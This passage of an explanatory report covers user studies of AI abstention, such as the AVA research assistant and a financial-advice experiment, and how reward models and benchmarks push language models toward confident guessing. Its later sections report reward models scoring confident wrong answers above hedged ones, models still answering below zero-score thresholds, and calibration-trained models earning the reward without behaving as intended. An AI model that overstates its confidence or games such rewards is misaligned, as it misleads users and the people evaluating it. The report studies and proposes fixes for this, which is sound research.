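|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as expert (115) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The effect of abstention differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount. The five-point fall among the non-experts was not significant on its own, so the evidence that abstention put them off is weak. How expert people thought they were predicted their response to abstention, but their actual accuracy before seeing any advice did not.

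Abstaining seems to have kept the self-rated experts using the AI's advice, rather than making them more receptive to it. Early on, when they had first made a poor choice, they took the advice about equally often in both groups (57% and 61%). Later, they took it 67% of the time if the AI had abstained and 41% if it had not. These percentages come from few people and are imprecise, but the pattern is similar to earlier research in which some radiologists stopped using AI advice because it took too much effort to weigh up.

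The AI's advice was always sound, so relying on it more could not hurt anyone here. If the advice had been wrong half the time, as in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, relying on it more could have led to more mistakes.

#### How much mental effort explains

Wolczynski and colleagues think that abstaining helps experts by sparing them effort. Someone with firm views has to weigh each recommendation against their own judgement, so they have less to weigh when the AI advises less often. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 out of 5, compared with 2.64). For everyone else, the figure was 2.81 in both conditions.

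However, lower effort explains only a small part of the result. The researchers estimate that it raised the experts' acceptance of advice by about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15. They measured effort after the last decision, so people who had gone along with the AI may simply have remembered the task as easier.

Another possible explanation lies in the comparison group, where on two of the middle decisions the AI recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen a good one. Experts might well find that irritating. The researchers checked whether experts who had met more disagreement took less advice later. They found no sign of it, but with so few experts they could have missed a real effect. A comparison with an AI that confirmed good choices would have been more convincing.

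Choosing the abstentions at random ruled out better advice as the cause of the change in behaviour, because the AI would have given good advice on the decisions where it abstained. But it also made the explanation in the instructions untrue, and without feedback nobody could find this out. People who use a system for months may notice whether it abstains on hard cases or easy ones, and their trust could change accordingly.

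### "I don't know" in professional work

AVA, the World Bank's research assistant, comes closer to what fact-checkers asked for, an AI that explains why it gives no answer. It answers questions using more than 4,000 World Bank reports and links its claims to the relevant pages. According to *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026), a separate model checks what share of the claims in a draft answer the reports support and whether the sources agree. If the support is too weak, AVA replies "I don't know", briefly gives the reason and suggests either another way to put the question or a related topic with better evidence.

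More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part between May and August 2025, and about 95% of them worked outside the World Bank. AVA abstained on 40% to 70% of questions at first, when its library held only about 50 reports. After the library grew to its full size in July, the abstention rate fell below 10% and stayed there. Most of the early abstentions were therefore about documents missing from the library, and adding reports reduced them more than any change of wording could have.

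#### What users made of it

The researchers interviewed 20 users, including university lecturers, policy analysts and charity staff. Most welcomed AVA's abstentions. One contrasted AVA with general chatbots that answer even when they are unsure, giving people the impression that "they will always have the answer". Another said "I don't know" was "half of the answer" he was looking for, because it pointed to a gap in the research. Others reworded their question until AVA could answer it.

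When AVA gives no answer, users can't safely assume that nobody has studied the question, because AVA searches only World Bank reports. A university study or a government survey may still have the answer.

Two interviewees saw the abstentions as a limitation. One said that if AVA kept doing it, "I'm just going to go and use Google." That may be sensible, because if AVA has explained what its reports lack, the user can search the web for exactly that. Several people wanted AVA itself to direct them to outside sources. But users who look elsewhere might accept a worse answer. One participant knew of this risk because he had started using AVA after ChatGPT gave him false information.

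Some objected mainly to the wording. One man thought "I don't know" sounded "rude" and wanted AVA to ask "do you mean?" and suggest alternatives. Another user suggested that when someone looks for information on a region, AVA could ask for a year, a mineral or a government agency to narrow the search. A third proposed "I am still learning about this", which is friendlier but less honest, since it implies that the answer will come with time.

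#### How far to trust the interviews

The interviewees had all agreed to talk about AVA, and people it had annoyed were probably less likely to agree. Of AVA's users, 73.4% used it in only one session. That figure can't show whether abstentions drove them away, because people also leave when they have found what they need. Most of the researchers worked for the World Bank, which has an interest in AVA's success.

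Among 118 users who answered a later survey, 82% agreed that AVA's insights were accurate and trustworthy. The abstentions can explain only part of this trust, because interviewees also cited AVA's page links and the World Bank's reputation. Some trusted it too much. One said that AVA "does not fabricate", but a system that abstains when its own check fails can still make mistakes that the check misses.

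### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect how people react.

| | Nahar and colleagues | Wolczynski and colleagues | Karnatak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rating replies to set questions | Invented financial decisions | Users' own work |
| Share of abstentions | 11% or 22% | 25% | 40% to 70%, later under 10% |
| Wording | "I'm unable to answer that question", sometimes with a general reason | "No advice available", with the policy explained beforehand | "I don't know", a reason and a suggestion |
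| Could the AI have given a good answer? | Always | Always | Unknown |
| Main evidence | Satisfaction | Taking later advice | Interviews |

Some of the conflict disappears when each measure is considered separately. A person can be annoyed by an abstention and still follow the AI's next piece of advice. Similarly, the participants who gave abstentions the lowest ratings did not think less of the AI overall.

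**Frequency** of abstention explains little of the difference between the studies. The financial AI abstained more often than the AI that Nahar and colleagues classed as abstaining frequently, yet self-rated experts responded well to it. In the rating experiment, frequency mattered only when the AI gave reasons, but abstentions without reasons were already rated so low that their ratings could hardly fall further. Frequency must matter at some point. The user who threatened to switch to Google was complaining about repeated abstentions, and a tool that cannot answer half of the questions is not much use, even if it admits this.

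**Expertise** has better support, since the financial experiment found opposite tendencies within a single design. It may matter partly because experts already have an answer of their own. All the participants in that experiment chose before they saw the AI's message, so a confident person could keep that choice. The people who rated replies to set questions were left without an answer. Many AVA users were also professionals who knew where else to look, but they did not all agree about abstentions, so expertise is not the whole explanation.

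**Stakes** probably matter too. A made-up statistic in a policy paper could embarrass its author, whereas someone rating answers in an experiment loses nothing if they are false. This would fit the survey in which chatbot users most wanted to know about low confidence on health and legal questions. But none of these three studies compared high stakes with low ones, so it is still a plausible guess that stakes affect how people react when an AI gives no answer.

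Wording mattered in the rating experiment, where one short clause raised satisfaction by 0.68 points. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research by Wester and colleagues in which people found a brief denial more frustrating than a reply that gave a reason or redirected them. AVA's wording was the most helpful of the three, but there was no version with plainer abstentions to compare it with.

In both experiments, the AI could have given a good answer every time it abstained. Neither experiment tested a truthful explanation such as "The police and hospital figures disagree, and a count that matches the records would help." Low ratings for "I'm unable to answer that question" are therefore weak evidence about how the resident would react to such an explanation.

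### Asking a question instead

An AI that lacks a detail, such as the dog's weight in the question about prednisone, can sometimes ask for it instead of abstaining. Several AVA users wanted help of this kind. But questions also change how carefully people read the answer that follows, as Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?*

The researchers gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a car, with a list of firm requirements for each. Half got the AI's recommendation straight away. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, which the AI then followed. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement. In one case, someone needed a smart lock installed within a week and told the AI they would rather install it themselves. The AI recommended a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

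| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the AI understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the AI (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more satisfied and more willing to accept the AI's recommendations. Acceptance rose by about as much for faulty recommendations as for correct ones, so people had not become better at telling them apart. They also felt less need to double-check, though their general trust in the AI was no higher.

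The effect was strongest for the parts of the decision that the AI had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people feel an issue has been dealt with once they have answered a question about it. The recommendations also matched participants' stated preferences more closely in those parts, which could also explain the higher acceptance, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

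The AI already had all the firm requirements when it asked these questions, so they were about preferences that made the recommendation more personal and did not replace abstentions. A question about the dog's weight would do more good, because without the weight any dose is a guess. But the owner may then feel that the AI has taken care of everything and not check the calculation. The AI could reduce this risk by showing its working, so that a multiplication error is easy to see.

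A clarifying question from the AI is also useful only if the user can answer it. The resident can explain what they meant by a vague question, but they can't settle the disagreement between the police and hospital records, so the AI still has to report that the evidence there is insufficient.

### When users stop saying "I don't know"

An AI that always gives an answer may also affect whether users admit their own ignorance. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (The Next Web, July 2026) reported that access to AI cut people's willingness to say "I don't know" from 44% to 3%. The article covers *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which describes five experiments with 3,132 people.

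Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave any question blank or write that they did not know. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked questions that this model almost always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people withheld an answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% with it. In the second, which used prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%, the figures reported in the headlines. The rate fell just as steeply, from 35% to 1%, when the AI's answer appeared on the screen unrequested.

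The news story combines results from different experiments. Only the third experiment measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when people had access to AI. It also found that people withheld an answer 17% of the time without AI and 1% with it. Some of the rise could come from this difference, because people who wrote "I don't know" also had to rate their confidence and presumably gave a low number. But even if they had all entered zero, average confidence in the remaining answers without AI would be only about 36, so the AI clearly made people more confident.

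In the pooled results of the experiments that measured accuracy, people with no financial incentive answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The researchers chose questions to make the AI fail, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about AI advice in general. Still, the drop shows that some people gave up answers they would have got right by themselves.

#### Was it unreasonable to answer?

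Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI's advice was usually wrong, relying on it cannot have been sensible delegation. But the participants did not know this. When the researchers put the questions to newer models, including GPT-5.5, all of them failed the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone used to a good chatbot could reasonably have expected a correct answer. It is unknown whether people would withhold their own judgement as rarely with an AI that is usually right, though with such an AI it would matter less.

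In the first two experiments, participants also had little reason to withhold an answer, because they lost nothing if they were wrong. In three later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When a reminder of this rule appeared with every question, people who had to choose whether to consult the AI did so on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They withheld an answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. Without AI, the same incentive raised the share of withheld answers from 32% to 41%.

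The financial incentive therefore helped but left most of the effect in place, seemingly because people were overconfident. In the third experiment, those who had both the AI and the incentive were 73.5% confident on average. Since rewards and penalties were equal, answering was worthwhile at any confidence above 50%, so their decision to answer made sense given how sure they were. A larger penalty would not necessarily correct their overconfidence.

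In all five experiments, the AI gave an answer whenever it worked. None tested what people would do if it abstained or said it had no reliable information about the film. If the AI had abstained, people would at least have had no wrong answer to copy, and people who had no AI got about three times as many questions right as people who had one.

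## How training rewards confident answers, and attempts to change that

How often an AI hedges or abstains depends largely on how its developer trained it. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the developer then adjusts it by rewarding some replies over others. These rewards can favour certainty, because people who compare replies may mark down the ones that hedge, and tests that grade answers as right or wrong usually give no credit for "I don't know". Researchers have found ways to reduce both problems, mostly in small models, though some of these methods lead the models to give fewer right answers.

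### How raters' choices become a habit

The usual way to train a chatbot on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two replies to the same question and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the scores predict the raters' choices. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula, in which only the gap between the two scores matters:

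P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters choose "Yes, the new limit cut road injuries by a third" over "Probably yes, but the records disagree" 60% of the time. The reward model can match this rate by scoring the first answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best strategy multiplies the original odds of the flat reply by e^(gap/α), where α is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot originally gave the two replies equally often and α is 0.1, the odds of the flat reply rise from 1 to about 58, and the hedged reply drops from half of all replies to less than 2%. Real training may stop short of this optimum, but a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

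#### Early evidence that raters dislike hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* examined how raters treated expressions of uncertainty in four collections of compared replies that developers had used to train a public reward model. Such expressions appeared in 5.02% of the rejected replies and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Raters liked plain statements best, since emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected replies (2.95% against 2.72%).

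These differences are small, and the hedged replies may have been worse in other ways. The reward model trained on the collections had a much stronger bias. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. With a gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies, the formula predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the collections, raters had preferred hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because the collections cover many other kinds of text, but it suggests that a reward model can greatly exaggerate raters' slight dislike of hedging.

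The chatbots of the time fit this account. Early versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the versions trained on human ratings expressed certainty more often. A version of GPT-3 trained on example answers but not on ratings still expressed uncertainty more often, which suggests that the ratings caused the change.

#### What later studies found

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) later confirmed this bias, reporting that reward models favoured replies with high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer. It proposes two changes to training, one of which trains the reward model on examples that include confidence scores. Both reduced calibration error and performed comparably to ordinary training.

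In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared identical answers with and without a hedge, so any difference in score came from the hedge and not from the quality of the answer. A good reward model that can identify the right answer should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five reward models they tested, including one at the top of a leading ranking, scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. The models' accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

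The researchers partly removed this bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's activations separately for hedged and plain answers, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted that direction whenever the model scored a reply. The corrected models preferred plain answers when they could identify the right answer and hedged ones when they could not. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

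A similar correction for stated confidence had mixed results. In one reward model, it raised the correlation between correctness and the confidence label the model favoured from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, which needed a gentler correction, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Fein and colleagues did not train chatbots with the corrected scores for hedging, so the effect on chatbots' replies is unknown.

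AI raters can have the opposite bias and prefer hedged replies. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines replies about images that GPT-4V had rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Much of the difference came from the word "suggests", which in a description of a picture often signals an inference ("the wet road suggests rain") rather than doubt about an answer. Still, developers who replace human raters with AI ones can't assume that the bias will disappear or keep the same direction, and teaching a model to hedge because a rater likes the style doesn't make it more honest.

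### Why tests reward guessing

Scoring alone can explain why models guess, whatever raters prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares models to students in an exam where a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn nothing. Guessing then scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a student who guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while one who answers "I don't know" is certain to earn nothing.

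The paper also explains why models produce so many wrong answers. In principle, a model could sort true statements from false ones by how likely it considers each one. Generating only true statements is at least as hard as this sorting, and Kalai and his co-authors prove that the rate of false statements is at least about twice the rate of sorting errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

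The proof applies to models whose probabilities still match the training text. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but the researchers argue that accuracy scores discourage developers from doing this. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a reworked version published in *Nature*, illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

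| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong (percentage points) | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Right when told to make a best guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its earlier lower score came from declining to answer more often rather than from being less able to answer correctly.

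Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its grading guide, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, which could include "I don't know", scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6. Replying "I don't know" could therefore score lower than giving a false answer.

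A grading guide could reverse this order by giving "I don't know" more points than a confident error. Such a guide is easy to write, but raters can follow it only if they notice the errors. If they miss one, they may grade the false answer as correct and score it higher than "I don't know".

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

In 2025, Kalai and his co-authors proposed stating a confidence threshold in the question and deducting points for wrong answers under the threshold rule explained earlier. They want developers to add this to established tests, such as SWE-bench for programming. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence while most of the prominent tests still reward guessing.

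The *Nature* version uses the term "open rubric" for questions that state the marking scheme. It also shows that giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalising mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only above 75% confidence. The threshold is the same if a wrong answer loses 3 points and abstaining earns nothing.

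They tested whether this marking would encourage developers to adopt a simple check against hallucinations. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The table shows the results when no marking scheme was stated. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores, which are rounded.

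| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some right answers from every model, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject it. When the marking scheme was stated, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties, including zero.

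The result at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers changed the check so that the model chose the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining. A penalty of one point per mistake made the check worthwhile for all four models, even when the questions did not mention the penalty. The experiment therefore supports penalising errors more strongly than it supports announcing the penalty.

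Stating the marking scheme in the question did make the models more careful. With a penalty of 1 and no check, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still too confident for the instructions to be enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

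#### Objections

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident an answer must be, so a model could do well on open-rubric tests and still misjudge what an ordinary user needs. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and no answer leaves out hedges and questions the model might ask the user. The resident who asks about the speed limit will not specify a penalty for mistakes, and the best reply may be a range with a reason.

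Penalizing wrong answers is also an old idea, as the researchers acknowledge. Their main addition is that the test-taker should know the penalty, which is standard in human exams but not in tests of AI.

There is more serious doubt about whether accuracy rankings cause models to guess. The experiment shows which scoring would favour the check, but not how developers respond to scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy, so rankings do not completely control what developers do. AA-Omniscience, a prominent test that penalises errors, does not guarantee caution either. Live in the Future, a technology site, reported that GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on the test in April 2026 but seldom declined to answer. When it did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten.

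The case for changing the scores is the same whatever caused a model to guess, because users choosing between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini need to know how often each is wrong.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Right-or-wrong marking also enters training directly. Developers often train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is the same whether the model was sure or guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence as well, and subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

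Reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81.

To see why honesty pays, suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model's average reward is highest when it states the true probability. With p at 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 if the model states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. When the model states the true probability, its average reward is p², which grows with p, so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right.

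Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be false and stating 0% confidence. Some other proper scoring rules would still favor this strategy even with the point for a right answer. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately false answer at 0% confidence would score zero. The false answer would score higher whenever the best honest answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

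#### Results

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack evidence. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including ones on science, mathematics and trivia.

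| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's results on HotpotQA nearly matched those of a model that always reports 100% confidence. Its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50). The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on these questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other sets, the error was 0.21, which is less than half the error after ordinary training but still high. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

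Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the instructions did. When the researchers told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. Writing the analysis reduced this to 0.03 but made the average response more than twice as long.

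In a separate run on mathematics problems, the researchers first showed the model 500 written examples of how to reason about uncertainty. This variant had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training and 50.9% after training with the calibration reward but without the examples. The researchers suspect that the examples made the model lose some of its existing knowledge.

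Others have since extended the method. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the probabilities a model gives to each confidence value it could write, and proves that the model scores best by writing the value closest to the true probability that its answer is right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model states while it reasons. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines rewards that can vary the credit for a right answer with the stated confidence. It reports that models trained on practical datasets can earn a higher confidence reward without behaving as the reward was meant to encourage. A proof that honesty earns the highest reward therefore does not guarantee that training will produce an honest model.

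### Training models to abstain

A calibrated model can still give many false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is wrong every time and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. They argue that it is often better to withhold such answers, especially from users who ignore warnings. The experiments on stated confidence support this argument, since people often accepted answers that came with clear signs of doubt.

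Developers can train a model to abstain by marking its answers as an exam might, for example with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. The larger the deduction, the more cautious the model should become. *Honesty over Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on what it calls reinforced hesitation, sets the deduction as high as 100 points in prompts for 11 leading models. At that level, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

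Early in training, a large deduction for mistakes can lead a model to stop answering. Suppose a model initially answers 20% of questions correctly, gaining one point for each correct answer and losing one for each mistake. If it answers everything, it averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it can immediately raise its score by abstaining on everything. But a model that never answers gets no feedback about which answers would have been right. Developers may therefore have to teach it the task first or raise the deduction gradually.

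The number of right answers lost has varied widely. The cautious mathematics model that Arora and colleagues trained lost few, whereas one that He and colleagues trained to follow an accuracy target lost far more and still fell short of a 90% target.

Training for abstention also fixes the deduction for wrong answers in advance, although the right deduction depends on the user's stakes. If a model is instead trained to state honest confidence, each application can set its own threshold and withhold answers below it. This works only if the confidence stays accurate on the questions that users ask. Small models were far from that in 2025, as the error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions shows.

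### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should handle uncertainty. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call this ranking vague. It doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, so it is compatible with any confidence threshold for answering. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining 0.1, a model should answer when it is 15% confident. If abstaining is worth 0.9, the model should abstain even at 85%.

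OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge, and to avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic's rule concerns how a model words its beliefs, so a developer could test it by comparing the wording with the model's internal confidence. The natural test for OpenAI's ranking, which concerns whether to answer at all, is how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained.

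The SimpleQA experiment comes close to the second kind of test. With no marking scheme stated, GPT-5 answered about 44% of the questions wrongly and abstained on about 7%, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 30% wrongly and abstained on about 33%. These figures alone do not show that either model broke a rule, because a model can be sincerely confident and wrong. The negative scores under stated penalties are clearer evidence of a fault, since the instructions stated when an answer was worth the risk. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, or they may have answered despite low confidence. A developer would need to measure their confidence on the same questions to find out which.
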